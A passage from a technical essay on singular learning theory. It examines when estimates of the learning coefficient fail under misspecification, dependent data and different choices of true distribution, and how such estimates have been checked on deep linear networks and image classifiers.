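or about 60 in this example. Sampling at β = 1/log n explores weights whose total loss is roughly log n above the minimum, or 14. The dip is deeper than that, so most samples stay inside it and never reach the part of the curve where the population loss is flat. For ξ = 1 this starts to happen at about 2,000 data points, where the depth of the dip and log n are equal.

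The second derivative of nK_n at a* is about 6na*², which is positive. As n grows, the part of the dip that the samples explore comes ever closer to a parabola. On average, the loss in a parabola with one weight is 1/(2β) above its minimum, so the estimate from ŵ tends to 1/2. At a million data points and ξ = 1, numerical integration of the leading terms gives 0.54. From w₀, the estimate is lower by the depth of the dip divided by log n:

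λ̂(w₀) ≈ 1/2 − 0.595 n^(1/3) |ξ|^(4/3)/log n.

This is about −3.8 for ξ = 1 and a million data points. It becomes more negative with more data, because n^(1/3) grows faster than log n. The estimate can therefore be negative even if the centre is the true global optimum and the sampler works perfectly.

Neither centre gives the population value of 1/4. Comparing two temperatures gives 1/2 again, because the nL_n(ŵ) in each average cancels and leaves only the 1/(2β) terms. The estimate correctly describes the empirical loss at the scale of the samples, but at that scale the empirical loss no longer has the shape of the population loss. The noise causes this discrepancy, so one possible remedy is to compute the loss from more data points than the n used in the formula.

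Watanabe used this example to show that prediction also follows a different law. Under the renormalizable condition, the average excess population loss of weights drawn from the posterior is (λ/β + ν)/n. In the near-circle model he finds

(Q/2) n^(−2/3), with Q a constant.

Ten times as much data therefore reduces the excess loss by a factor of 4.6 instead of 10. We can check this from a*, since K(a*) = a*⁴/2 is proportional to n^(−2/3). The same check shows that Q should be 0.33. The published value, 0.83, is too large by a factor of 2^(4/3) because Watanabe dropped the 2 from the formula for a* when he took the average. His quadratic approximation also makes the dip twice as deep as it is, but neither error affects the exponent of n.

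With Q = 0.33 and a million data points, the average excess loss is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. For a correct regular model with one weight, at β = 1, it would be 10⁻⁶.

Watanabe's formulas also imply that, at β = 1, averaging the model's distributions over the posterior gives a prediction whose expected loss is lower than L(w₀) by (Q/2)n^(−2/3). No single value of a can achieve this. The average can because the posterior spreads along a curve of means, and the average of points on a curve lies on its inner side, which here is closer to the mean of q. The same fluctuations that raise the loss of individual weights therefore improve the averaged prediction.

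### A circle of best distributions

In the circle model, the mean is (cos θ, sin θ) and q is centred at the origin. Every θ has the same population loss, so the excess loss K is zero everywhere. The volume of weights with K below ε doesn't shrink as ε goes to 0, so its exponent is 0. Essential uniqueness fails in every neighbourhood of every θ.

A particular sample does prefer one angle. Let θ̂ be the direction of the sample mean, and let R/√n be its length. R is random, with an average of 1.25. Then

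nL_n(θ) = nL_n(θ̂) + √n R [1 − cos(θ − θ̂)].

The population loss is flat, but the total empirical loss has a valley of depth 2√n R. The sampled angles follow a von Mises distribution, the analogue of a normal distribution on a circle, with concentration κ = β√n R. The estimate from the fitted angle is

λ̂(θ̂) = κ [1 − I₁(κ)/I₀(κ)] ≈ 1/2 + 1/(8κ),

where I₀ and I₁ are modified Bessel functions. For a million data points and R = 1, κ is 72 and the estimate is 0.502. A user who saw only this number would conclude that the model has a single well-determined weight.

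All angles are population optima, so w₀ could be any of them. If we choose one before seeing the data, the estimate there is 1/2 − κ[1 − cos(w₀ − θ̂)]. This is close to 1/2 if w₀ is near θ̂, and about −144 if w₀ is opposite θ̂ and R = 1. The average over datasets is 1/2 − 1.25√n/log n, which gives the −90 in the table.

In the earlier example with means (a, 1 − a²), choosing the better of the two best distributions lowers the total loss by 0.56√n on average. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* proves the √n term only for finitely many best distributions, but on the circle, where there are infinitely many, direct calculation gives a reduction of 1.25√n. The paper also notes a term of order n^(1/3) in the near-circle example.

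Sampling only near one optimum solves the problem in the two-distribution example, but not on the circle. Restricting θ to a short arc that contains θ̂ leaves the estimate near 1/2 for large n, because the width of the sampled region shrinks as n^(−1/4)√(log n) and eventually fits inside the arc.

### Why the estimate no longer matches the free energy

The estimate was meant to recover the coefficient of log n in the free energy. It doesn't do that either in the near-circle and circle models, even if we subtract nL_n(ŵ) from the free energy to remove the terms of order n^(1/3) and √n.

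The logarithmic term depends on the width of the region where the posterior concentrates. For a parabola in one weight with second derivative C, this width is proportional to 1/√C, which contributes (1/2) log C to the free energy. In a regular case, C grows in proportion to n, so the contribution is (1/2) log n. In the near-circle model, C is 6na*² and grows as n^(2/3), which gives (1/3) log n. On the circle, C is √n R, which gives (1/4) log n.

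The estimator returns 1/2 in all three cases, while the coefficients in the free energy are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. This is because the average rise in total loss is 1/(2β) for any parabola in one weight. The samples spread further in a wider parabola, which exactly offsets its lower curvature.

The failure can also be described as a wrong choice of temperature. Exactly one β makes the average of nL_n(w) equal to the free energy (Watanabe's Theorem 3). This result needs no condition on the variance and holds for all four models, but the rule that sets β to 1/log n can fail. Equating 1/(2β) with the logarithmic term gives approximately 1.5/log n for the near-circle and 2/log n for the circle.

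### Signs of failure in the samples

The wide normal, the near-circle and the circle have population coefficients of 1/2, 1/4 and 0, but the estimate from the fitted weight is about 1/2 for all three. An estimate that is stable and positive, or that agrees across temperatures, is therefore not evidence that relatively finite variance holds.

Other statistics of the sampled losses can share this weakness. Imai proposed estimating λ by β² times the variance of nL_n(w) over the samples, which requires no centre. For a parabola with one weight, this estimate is also 1/2, so it cannot distinguish these three models. Hayashi and colleagues suggest using Imai's estimate to detect overfitting. They multiply it by log n, subtract the result from the average of nL_n(w) to estimate nL_n(w₀), and compare this with the trained network's loss. In the near-circle model, this gives nL_n(ŵ) to leading order,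 so it would fail to detect the dip of 60. Their derivation assumes relatively finite variance, which excludes this example, but a user with real data doesn't know whether the assumption holds.

The functional variance V_n separates the cases. If the condition holds, (β/2)V_n approaches a constant, the singular fluctuation. In the near-circle model, as Watanabe points out, it grows without limit. Its average there is 0.33 n^(1/3) to leading order, or 33 at a million data points. On the circle the average is about 0.63√n, or 630 at the same n. For the wide normal with variance 4, it is 2.

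One can compute V_n from the samples already drawn for the estimate if one records the loss on each data point separately. A single value is not very informative for a large network, because even a well-behaved regular model has a ν of about half its number of weights. It is more useful to compare values of V_n at different n. Steady growth as a power of n would suggest that noise, rather than the population loss, determines the estimate.

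That warning would be useful because estimates can rarely be compared directly with the theory. Watanabe's *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010) says that if q is both unrealizable and singular, λ and ν "remain unknown constants". Low-rank maps and models with one weight are exceptions because they are simple enough to solve exactly.

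## What stands in for the true distribution when the data are real?

Each toy model so far came with a known q. For web text and other real data, to assume a true distribution is to make three separate assumptions:

- **Existence:** some probability distribution q produces the data points.
- **Independence:** the data points are independent draws from q.
- **Realizability:** the model can match q.

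The choice of q matters because λ depends on it. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with a single weight w between 0 and 1. The model computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If f₁ generated the data, the best w is 1 and λ = 1/2. If f₂ did, the best w is 0 and λ = 1/16.

### Which results use which assumption

The volume law assumes the least about the true distribution q. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) states it for any non-negative analytic function on the weight space. q matters only because it defines the population loss, and the law holds even for a loss that doesn't come from a probability model.

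The same paper also proves a theorem that needs all three assumptions. It concerns a code in which the sender first transmits a description of a distribution and then the data, encoded with that distribution. For n independent draws from a realizable q, the message exceeds the length of the ideal code built from q by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded remainder. The λ log n term is the length needed to specify a distribution within about 1/n of q. If q were unrealizable, every distribution in the model would diverge from q by at least some fixed amount, and the excess length would grow in proportion to n.

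| Result | Independent draws? | Realizable q? | Relatively finite variance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ exists as a volume exponent | No | No | No |
| The free energy contains λ log n, and the estimator converges to λ | Yes | No | Yes |
| Watanabe's bound E[U_n²] < 1 on the estimator's noise | Yes | Yes | Follows from realizability |
| The two-part code has excess length λ log n | Yes | Yes | Follows from realizability |

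The coding theorem also guarantees less for text than it appears to. It assumes that every setting of the weights gives every possible data point a probability of at least some p_min > 0. Urdshals and colleagues count a whole context window as one data point, which is 2,048 tokens in the Pythia language models they study. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^9,600 possible windows, so p_min is below 10^(−9,600). By our calculation, the volume bounds in the proof allow a remainder of λ log(1/p_min), which is more than 22,000λ. By comparison, λ log n is about 18λ for a hundred million windows. The actual remainder may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

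### An unlimited source or the finite corpus

One candidate for q is an idealized source that could produce text like the corpus forever. Daniel Murfet takes this view in his interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. By "loss" he usually means the population loss, and he says that its geometry matters, rather than the geometry of the loss on a fixed finite dataset. With this choice, λ describes more than the particular texts collected. But many sources could have produced the same corpus, and we can't tell from the corpus which one is meant.

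The other candidate for the true distribution q is the corpus itself, with each of its N data points given probability 1/N. Draws with replacement are then independent, and the population loss is L_N, the average loss over the corpus, which takes one pass to compute. No language model with a softmax output can realize this q, because such a model gives some probability to every sequence, including those outside the corpus. That alone doesn't rule out this choice of q, since the free energy result doesn't require realizability.

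But λ now describes a different function. Take the squared-mean model from the previous section, with mean (a², 0) and an idealized q that is standard normal in the plane. Its population loss has λ = 1/4. On a corpus of N points, the loss is, up to a constant,

a⁴/2 − a²ξ/√N,

where ξ is a standard normal draw that is fixed once the corpus is. If ξ is negative, the a² term dominates near a = 0 and the minimum is a parabola. If ξ is positive, there are two minima, one on each side of zero, and both are parabolas. Either way λ = 1/2, however large the corpus.

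The idealized value still applies at larger tolerances. For ξ = −1 and a million data points, the two terms are equal where the excess loss is 4 × 10⁻⁶. The volume of low-loss weights scales with exponent 1/4 for tolerances well above this and 1/2 for tolerances well below it.

Some degeneracy remains when q changes. If the model's mean is ab, the corpus loss is (ab − x̄)²/2 plus a constant, where x̄ is the sample mean. Its minima form a curve, and λ is still 1/2. This redundancy comes from the way the weights enter the model, so it doesn't depend on the data. In the squared-mean model, the extra degeneracy requires q to have a mean of exactly zero in the first coordinate, so even the slightest sampling noise removes it.

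Taking the corpus as q also changes the result for the near-circle, Watanabe's counterexample. The loss on the corpus has a single minimum with positive curvature, so the case is regular and relatively finite variance holds. The coefficient is then 1/2. The estimator returns this value from the fitted weight, so its estimate is correct for the corpus but not for the source. However, the variance condition holds only with a large constant. For ξ = 1 and a million data points, the mean square of the log density ratio near the minimum is about 53 times its mean, compared with about 2 times in a realizable case.

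The two choices of q are hard to tell apart when n is much smaller than N. The corpus loss differs from the source's loss by noise of order 1/√N, but drawing n samples from the corpus adds much larger noise, of order 1/√n. We can begin to distinguish the corpus's minimum from the source's only when n is comparable to N or greater.

### Watanabe's unknown information source

Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, offers a way to justify q without claiming that it exists in the world. He starts from a person who writes down a model p(x|w) and a prior φ(w) while knowing that both are fictions. Under this model and prior, the data are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a data set doesn't depend on the order of its points.

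Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a distribution q at random and then drawn every data point independently from q. For example, early flips of a coin with unknown bias carry information about later ones, but the flips are independent once the bias is known.

When the data are real, a probability distribution Q over possible distributions q takes the place of a single known q. The analyst's own model and prior are a special case, in which q is p(x|w) and Q comes from the prior. Watanabe argues that it is contradictory to accept this case while denying that any q and Q exist. The theorems are the same whether q and Q are facts about the world or only objects in the analyst's mathematics, but the results are interpreted differently. Measures such as cross-validation have an objective meaning if there are scientific grounds for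 q, but they assess the model only within the analysis if q exists only there.

Most of the theory carries over, including the free energy expansion and the formulas for the loss on new data. The proofs still need essential uniqueness and relatively finite variance, and de Finetti's theorem guarantees neither. The paper's matrix factorization experiments don't test whether the theory carries over, because Watanabe generated the data from a distribution in the model.

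The argument derives independence from exchangeability, but real data may not be exchangeable. Anyone who uses a model that ignores order is treating order as irrelevant, and they may be wrong. Shuffling the data makes the order uninformative, but de Finetti's theorem also requires a sequence that could continue forever, and reading a finite corpus once doesn't give one. Suppose the corpus contains only two items, A and B, and we read it once in random order. We see AB or BA, never AA or BB. Independent draws from q can't give this result, whether q is fixed or random. The discrepancy is small when the sample is a tiny part of a large corpus.

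Watanabe relaxes the assumptions for regression with fixed inputs, where the outputs may be independent without being identically distributed. The widely applicable information criterion, which adds the functional variance per data point to the training loss, still estimates the expected loss at those inputs, but leave-one-out cross-validation does not. Next-token prediction doesn't fit this case, because each token is the output for one context and part of the input for the next. For time series, Watanabe says methods of evaluation are "not yet fully constructed".

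### Extensions to dependent data

Urdshals and colleagues call the need for independence "a severe theoretical weakness" when singular learning theory is applied to language. They say researchers can extend its results to dependent data such as Markov processes, usually by assuming some form of ergodicity, meaning that averages along one long sequence converge to averages over the whole process. They think natural language probably violates this assumption.

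They treat each context-length chunk of text as one data point. This is a fair description of a data loader that serves chunks independently, but not of how people write. They concede that it doesn't cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It also doesn't cover most measures of a model's abilities, which depend on the probability of a long continuation given a prompt. They find it plausible that the loss and λ are unaffected to leading order, but leave the question open.

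Results for dependent data exist outside singular learning theory, but those closest to this problem rely on some form of regularity. *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources* (2014) covers Markov chains, with formulas that contain the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the model's distribution. In a singular model this determinant is zero at the optimum, so its logarithm is infinite. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025) studies independent sequences with dependence inside each one, including a simple linear transformer. But its goal is to recover the parameters, which is impossible along directions that leave the model unchanged. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) still states Watanabe's theorems for independent draws.

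Suppose the model is normal with mean w and variance 1, and each data point is standard normal but has correlation 0.9 with the one before it, falling geometrically over longer gaps. The empirical loss is a parabola with the same curvature as for independent data, so the estimate measured from the fitted weight is exactly 1/2. But the sample mean has 19 times the variance it would have with independent draws, so the average estimate measured from w₀ is 1/2 − 19/(2 log n), or about −0.19 at a million data points. This example suggests that short-range dependence acts like the misfit in the previous section, increasing the noise without changing λ.

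Long-range dependence can distort the estimate more. Suppose correlations decay so slowly that the variance of the sample mean shrinks only as 1/√n. In the squared-mean model, the noise then outweighs the a⁴ term at the scale of the sampled weights, and the estimate from the fitted weight tends to 1/2 instead of 1/4, even though the model can exactly match the distribution of each data point taken alone.

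### The coefficient as geometry and as Bayesian complexity

We can thus read an estimate of λ geometrically, as the exponent with which the volume of low-loss weights shrinks, or in Bayesian terms, as the coefficient of log n in the free energy. The two readings agree when the theory's assumptions hold, but the near-circle shows that they can differ when relatively finite variance fails.

The geometric reading works with any data source, including the corpus, as long as the population loss is analytic near w*. Lau and colleagues also prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged, though it can change the volume at any particular tolerance. The weakness of the geometric reading is that λ is a limit as the tolerance goes to zero, and it isn't obvious why differences in loss far too small to detect should matter.

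In the Bayesian reading, the solution that the posterior favours can depend on n. Suppose one solution has a population loss 0.001 lower than another but a coefficient λ that is 50 higher. To leading order, their free energies are equal when 0.001n = 50 log n, at about 670,000 data points. With less data the posterior favours the solution with the lower coefficient, and with more it favours the one with the lower loss. This trade-off is the usual argument for calling λ a measure of complexity. The calculation assumes independent draws and relatively finite variance, and it ignores bounded terms that can change the n at which the free energies are equal.

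*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) extends singular learning theory to general loss functions, which weakens the theory's link to probability models but does not remove it. The paper also develops a version for finite samples, on the grounds that Watanabe's results are asymptotic and often require users to check technical conditions.

Claims about degeneracy itself need only the geometric reading, provided that the estimate tracks the volume exponent. These include the claim that a network became less degenerate between two checkpoints, and the link to quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. Urdshals and colleagues compare the volume of one rounding cell with the volume of weights whose excess loss is below ε. For a network with d weights, this gives about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, without using a posterior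 or independent draws. The comparison is heuristic, because a cell of small enough volume can still extend outside a long, thin region.

The formula also can't explain the size of the effect they measured. They allowed the loss to rise by ε = 0.5, so log₂(1/ε) is 1. Their estimates of λ are in the hundreds, and the smallest network has 14 million weights, so the formula gives less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per weight. They found a close linear relation between the estimates and the number of rounding values needed, which is evidence that the estimates track compressibility, but not that this formula is the reason.

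Other claims depend on the Bayesian reading, including the claims that a posterior gives more weight to a solution because its λ is lower, that it will switch solutions at a certain sample size, and that λ/n is the expected excess loss of a Bayesian prediction on new data. The claim that ordinary training tends toward solutions with low λ also requires a step from Bayesian learning to stochastic gradient descent. Murfet tells Filan that expecting similar transitions in training is not yet "a theoretically justified step", and treats it as a prediction to test by experiment.

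## How far have the estimates been checked on different models and data?

Researchers can check an estimate directly only where they can calculate the true coefficient algebraically. The largest such checks use deep linear networks. For networks trained on images, the true coefficient is unknown, so the evidence is indirect.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by a chain of weight matrices, with no nonlinearity between them. Any function it computes could be computed by a single matrix, but its loss is highly degenerate because many choices of weight matrices have the same product. In 2024 the mathematician Miki Aoyagi derived a formula that gives the learning coefficient of these networks from their layer widths and the rank of the target map.

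Lau and colleagues generated random networks in six sizes, from about a thousand weights to 100 million, with 54 to 100 networks of each size. They reduced the rank of about half the weight matrices to vary the degeneracy, and used the generating weights as w*. Each input coordinate was uniform between −10 and 10, and the label was the network's output with no noise added. They used n = 10⁵ data points for the two smallest sizes and n = 10⁶ for the others. SGLD ran for 10,000 or 50,000 steps, and the estimates used only the last tenth.

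The estimates were close to the theoretical values at every size, although some chains diverged. In a second experiment, Lau and colleagues trained each network by stochastic gradient descent for 50,000 steps and estimated the coefficient at the trained weights, with similar accuracy.

Labels without noise make this the easiest case. At the generating weights, the loss is zero on every data point, so w* minimizes the empirical loss for every sample. The extra loss f(x, w) of any other setting is never negative. If M is the largest value of f at a given w, then

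E[f²] ≤ M·K(w),

and M goes to zero as w approaches w*. With label noise of the size that the model assumes, E[f²] is about 2K instead. Noiseless labels therefore remove almost all of the fluctuation that relatively finite variance has to control. They also remove the bias of an estimate measured from w₀.

Comparing true with trained weights is also less informative when there is no label noise. Lau and colleagues were concerned about using the same data to find the weights and to estimate the coefficient. This problem cannot arise without label noise, because trained weights then cannot fit the sample better than the true weights do.

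There is also a discrepancy in the theoretical values. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest local coefficient among all optimal weights, while the estimates are for randomly chosen optimal weights, where the local coefficient may be larger. For example, suppose a network has two 2×2 matrices and the target map is zero:

- If both matrices have rank 1, the product can change in three independent directions to first order, so the coefficient is 3/2.
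- If the first matrix is invertible and the second is zero, all four entries of the second matrix matter, so the coefficient is 2.

The formula gives 3/2 for both. Lau and colleagues point out the distinction and say they don't expect the values to differ much.

### A benchmark with exact local values

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, remove this discrepancy by constructing optimal weights whose local coefficient they can calculate. Some are "special" points, the network's most degenerate optima, in networks of up to about 100 million weights. Others are "generic" points, which are usually less degenerate. Calculating the coefficient at a generic point requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limits the networks to about 10,000 weights. The labels contain Gaussian noise, and n is 10⁶.

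One study compared SGLD with four other samplers. Two, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, adapt the step size for each weight to recent gradients, and the other two use momentum. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes that gave accurate averages. In the larger networks, the two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked the coefficients of different networks correctly.

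The errors depended on how degenerate the point was. In the smaller networks, SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic points but consistently too low at special points. The adaptive samplers' estimates were systematically too high at generic points, which Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain. When two networks differ in degeneracy, part of the difference between their estimates can therefore come from sampler error.

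To compare special and generic points, Hitchcock and Hoogland used the step size with the best average accuracy for each sampler. This complicates the interpretation because a slightly large step raises the estimate and could offset the downward bias from measuring at w₀. Users with real data can't choose a step size this way because they don't know the true coefficient.

Current theory doesn't explain why the samplers work as well as they do. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights. With two or more layers, the gradient of the loss grows too fast for the standard proofs of SGLD's convergence to apply.

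The network can represent every target map in both benchmarks. Lau and colleagues tested trained weights without label noise, while Hitchcock and Hoogland added noise but started from exact optima. Most applications combine trained weights with noisy labels, which neither benchmark tests. The earlier example with 100 coordinates shows that this combination can affect the estimate even when the true distribution is realizable.

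Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the coefficient of a deep linear network always equals half the local codimension, which is the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of optima. In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound. The squared-mean model has one such direction but a coefficient of 1/4 rather than 1/2, because its loss rises as a⁴. A sampler could therefore pass every test on deep linear networks and still fail on a loss of this kind.

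### Exact values for other models

*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) extends the formula to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The derivation divides the inputs into regions according to which units are active. Within a region the network is linear, so the coefficient becomes a sum of coefficients for linear networks. Aoyagi assumes relatively finite variance and measures the loss by the distance to a target network of the same form, so the model can always represent the target. The paper also covers a softmax output, but with a squared-error loss instead of the cross-entropy that classifiers normally use. It provides coefficients that could be used to test an estimator, but does not test one.

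*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* gives an algorithm for models with two weights whose excess loss behaves like a polynomial. The algorithm plots each term's exponents as a point and takes the convex region above and to the right of these points, called the Newton polygon. If the coordinates are suitable and the diagonal enters this region at (δ, δ), the learning coefficient is 1/δ. For w₁²w₂⁴, the diagonal enters at (4, 4), so the coefficient is 1/4.

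Much of the work is finding suitable coordinates. For (w₁ − w₂)², the diagonal enters at (1, 1), which would give a coefficient of 1. Replacing w₁ − w₂ with a single new coordinate moves the entry point to (2, 2) and gives the correct value, 1/2. The paper defines the coefficient for a realizable target, but the algorithm requires only a polynomial, so it could also calculate λ for an unrealizable target whose excess loss is a polynomial.

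*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives formulas for networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. The paper applies them to addition modulo a prime p. Each of the K hidden units has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights, and rescaling one set can be undone by rescaling the other. In the general formula, each unit therefore contributes 3p − 1 directions that change the network's function, so

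λ = K(3p − 1)/2,

up to a maximum set by the number of functions the network can express. With p = 7 and K = 10, the coefficient is 100, while half the number of weights is 105. Almost all of the weights count, so this formula describes only mild degeneracy. It applies near a "true solution", where the target is reachable. Special solutions that use fewer distinct units have lower coefficients.

So far, except in Watanabe's low-rank experiment, these formulas are all for targets that the model can represent. The estimates in that experiment agreed with theory, but its models satisfy the relatively finite variance condition, so it doesn't show what happens when that condition fails.

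### Networks trained on images

Lau and colleagues also estimated the coefficient for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, during training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024 and the momentum from 0 to 0.9, changing one at a time and repeating each run with five random seeds. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and greater momentum lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy. Stronger L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, also lowered the estimate. Training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not distinguish between these networks.

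The ordering is consistent, but nobody knows the true coefficients, so Lau and colleagues interpret only differences between networks measured under the same conditions. They kept the sampler's settings fixed within each set of runs and removed the few estimates that were negative or came from diverging chains.

Constant settings don't guarantee a correct ordering, because the sampler may respond to curvature as well as to λ. In a direction where the loss is a parabola, the contribution to λ is 1/2 whatever the curvature h is. But a short chain does not have time to spread out in directions of low curvature. In the learning-rate and momentum experiments, the chains had 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷. If n is the 50,000 training images, nβ is about 4,620. Ignoring minibatch noise, we calculate that each direction contributes about

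(1/2)(1 − e^(−2.8h))

at the end of the chain. For h = 0.1, this is 0.12 instead of 0.5. Training with a high learning rate tends to end where the curvature is low, which would lower the estimate even if λ were unchanged.

The deep linear experiments are much less vulnerable to this problem, because their exponent is between 43h and 360h instead of 2.8h, and their wide range of inputs makes the curvature itself larger. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that the ResNet18 chains were long enough. A direct test would be to run the ResNet18 chains for much longer and check whether the ordering stays the same.

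Three smaller experiments test other properties of the estimator:

- **Entropy-SGD:** This training method looks for weights with low local free energy, so theory predicts a lower coefficient than for ordinary training. Lau and colleagues confirmed this over 80 training runs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.
- **Rescaling:** Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a constant and dividing the next by it leaves the function and λ unchanged. The estimate also stayed the same as the constant varied over eight orders of magnitude, although Lau and colleagues had to adjust the sampler by hand to match.
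- **Minibatches:** For a small ReLU network with a reachable target and no label noise, SGLD agreed with a slower sampler that uses all the data and corrects its numerical errors. The data sets had between 100 and 100,000 points.

These results support using the estimator to make comparisons, but they do not show whether its individual values are accurate. The MNIST network had 1.9 million weights and an estimate of about 1,000. With 60,000 training images, that estimate corresponds to an average rise in loss of 0.18 per image, from almost zero. When the loss is this far above its minimum, it may not scale with the exponent that defines λ.

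### Do trained networks satisfy the variance condition?

Lau and colleagues write that it is "unclear how reasonable" the assumption of relatively finite variance is for real data. The theory separately assumes that the log density ratio is analytic in the weights. ResNet18 violates this assumption because its ReLU units have a kink at zero.

One ReLU unit shows why the kink may be harmless. Let the model's mean be max(0, x − b), let the target be max(0, x), and let x be uniform between −1 and 1. With noise of variance 1, the excess loss near b = 0 is

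b²/4 − b³/6 for b ≥ 0, and b²/4 − b³/12 for b < 0.

The third derivative jumps at zero, so the loss isn't analytic and Watanabe's proof doesn't cover this model. The proof's conclusion about the volume is still correct, because the quadratic term is the same on both sides of zero, which keeps the volume exponent at 1/2. The variance condition also holds, because the target is reachable. Networks built only from smooth functions, such as softmax and GELU (a smooth alternative to ReLU), don't have this jump.

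The variance condition depends on what happens along flat directions. Hitchcock and Hoogland list many changes to the weights that do not change a network's function. Some are possible at any weights, such as rescaling adjacent ReLU layers or inserting a matrix and its inverse between linear layers. Others depend on the weights or the data, such as changing the outgoing weights of a unit that never activates. In all cases the extra loss f is zero on every data point, so these directions do not by themselves violate the condition.

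Trouble arises when a change in the weights alters the function but leaves the average loss almost the same. For a squared-error loss, the curvature in a direction v is

E‖∂_v F‖² + E[(F − target)·∂_v²F],

where F is the network's output and ∂_v is the derivative in direction v. The first term measures how much the output changes. The second multiplies the remaining error by the rate at which the output bends. If the target is reachable, the second term is zero. If it isn't, the second term can be negative and cancel the first, as in Watanabe's near-circle counterexample.

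The same cancellation can occur in a linear network that has to choose between two features. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables, and the targets are x₁ and ρx₂ plus noise of variance 1, with ρ between 0 and 1. The network has only one hidden unit, so it can transmit only one combination of the inputs. The best network transmits x₁ and ignores x₂. If it starts to mix in a small amount s of x₂, and adjusts its output to match, then

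K ≈ (1 − ρ)s² and E[f²] ≈ (2 + ρ²)s².

The ratio of E[f²] to K is 2 at ρ = 0, where the target is reachable, 4.5 at ρ = 0.5, and about 300 at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 1 the two features are equally useful, and the network can move from one to the other through different functions that all have the same population loss. Essential uniqueness therefore fails, and no constant satisfies the condition.

Almost any small change in the data would break an exact tie, unless a symmetry in the data enforces it, which suggests that exact failures are rare. Near ties are more plausible in a network that lacks the capacity for every useful feature. The condition then holds, but only with a large constant, and the sample may be too small to detect the difference. In the example, sampling noise changes the best-fitting map by about 1/√n, so with 10,000 data points, a gap of 0.01 between the features is hard to distinguish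 from a tie.

If we take the 50,000 training images as the true distribution q, the ResNet18 networks that reached zero training loss come close to satisfying the condition. They predict every training label almost perfectly, so other weights can do only slightly better on any image. The extra loss f is then almost never negative, and the bound for noiseless labels applies approximately. This doesn't extend to a wider population of images, on which the networks still make mistakes, or to a language model, which can't predict every next token with certainty.

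### A test with an unreachable target

Testing the estimates on a singular model with a known coefficient and a target it cannot represent would distinguish between these possibilities. A deep linear network with a narrow layer can serve as such a model at almost any scale. For example, the network could have 100 independent standard normal inputs, 100 outputs and one hidden layer of 10 units. It could then represent only maps of rank at most 10, so it could not represent a target of rank 100. The labels should contain noise, and the researcher should estimate the coefficient at trained weights.

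Two targets would test different outcomes:

| Target map | Best maps of rank 10 | Population λ | Expected estimate from trained weights as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values all different | One | 950 | 950 |
| Identity | A continuous family | 500 | 950 |

Singular values measure how strongly a map stretches its inputs in different directions. If the singular values are all different, the best rank-10 map keeps the ten strongest directions. Rank-10 maps near it vary in 10 × (100 + 100 − 10) = 1,900 independent directions, and the loss curves upward in all of them, so λ is half of 1,900, or 950. Relatively finite variance holds. Watanabe's experiment was a small version of this case, but it did not use trained weights as a centre.

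When the target is the identity, any ten perpendicular directions are equally good. The best maps form a family with 10 × 90 = 900 dimensions, which leaves 1,000 directions in which the loss rises, so λ is 500. On a particular sample, however, some choices fit better than others, as in the circle model. The empirical loss then has curvature in all 1,900 directions, and the estimate should tend to 950.

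An estimate near 950 for the first target would show that the estimator can handle a large misfit at trained weights. An estimate near 950 for the second target would confirm that the result can nearly double when the variance condition fails. The researcher could also make the singular values gradually more equal, to find how close they must be before the estimate at a given n is affected. Recording the functional variance V_n would show whether its growth with n is a usable warning in a network of this size.

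## What does n do in the formula?

In the theory, n is the number of data points used to compute the loss, and it also sets the range of losses that the sampler explores. We can separate these two roles because a user can change n without changing the data set.

### Only the product nβ matters

In the sampled distribution, n and β appear only as the product nβ, which multiplies L_N(w), the average loss over the N data points in use. The same is true of the SGLD step that Lau and colleagues use and of the final estimate. Suppose one user sets n to a million and β to 1/13.8, and another sets n to 72,400 and β to 1. If they use the same data, step size and γ, they sample the same distribution and should get the same estimate.

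The product nβ also determines how strongly the loss competes with the localizing term. In a direction where the loss is a parabola with curvature h, the contribution to the estimate is

(1/2) · nβh/(nβh + γ).

Directions with curvature far below γ/(nβ) therefore add little to the estimate. This threshold is 0.0014 for γ = 100 and nβ = 72,400. The same settings also lower the estimate when the loss is not parabolic. In the squared-mean model, where the excess loss is a⁴/2, the estimate falls from 0.25 to 0.21, even without sampling noise. Raising n with γ fixed lowers the threshold, so more directions contribute and the estimate can rise for this reason alone.

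### Which losses the sampler explores

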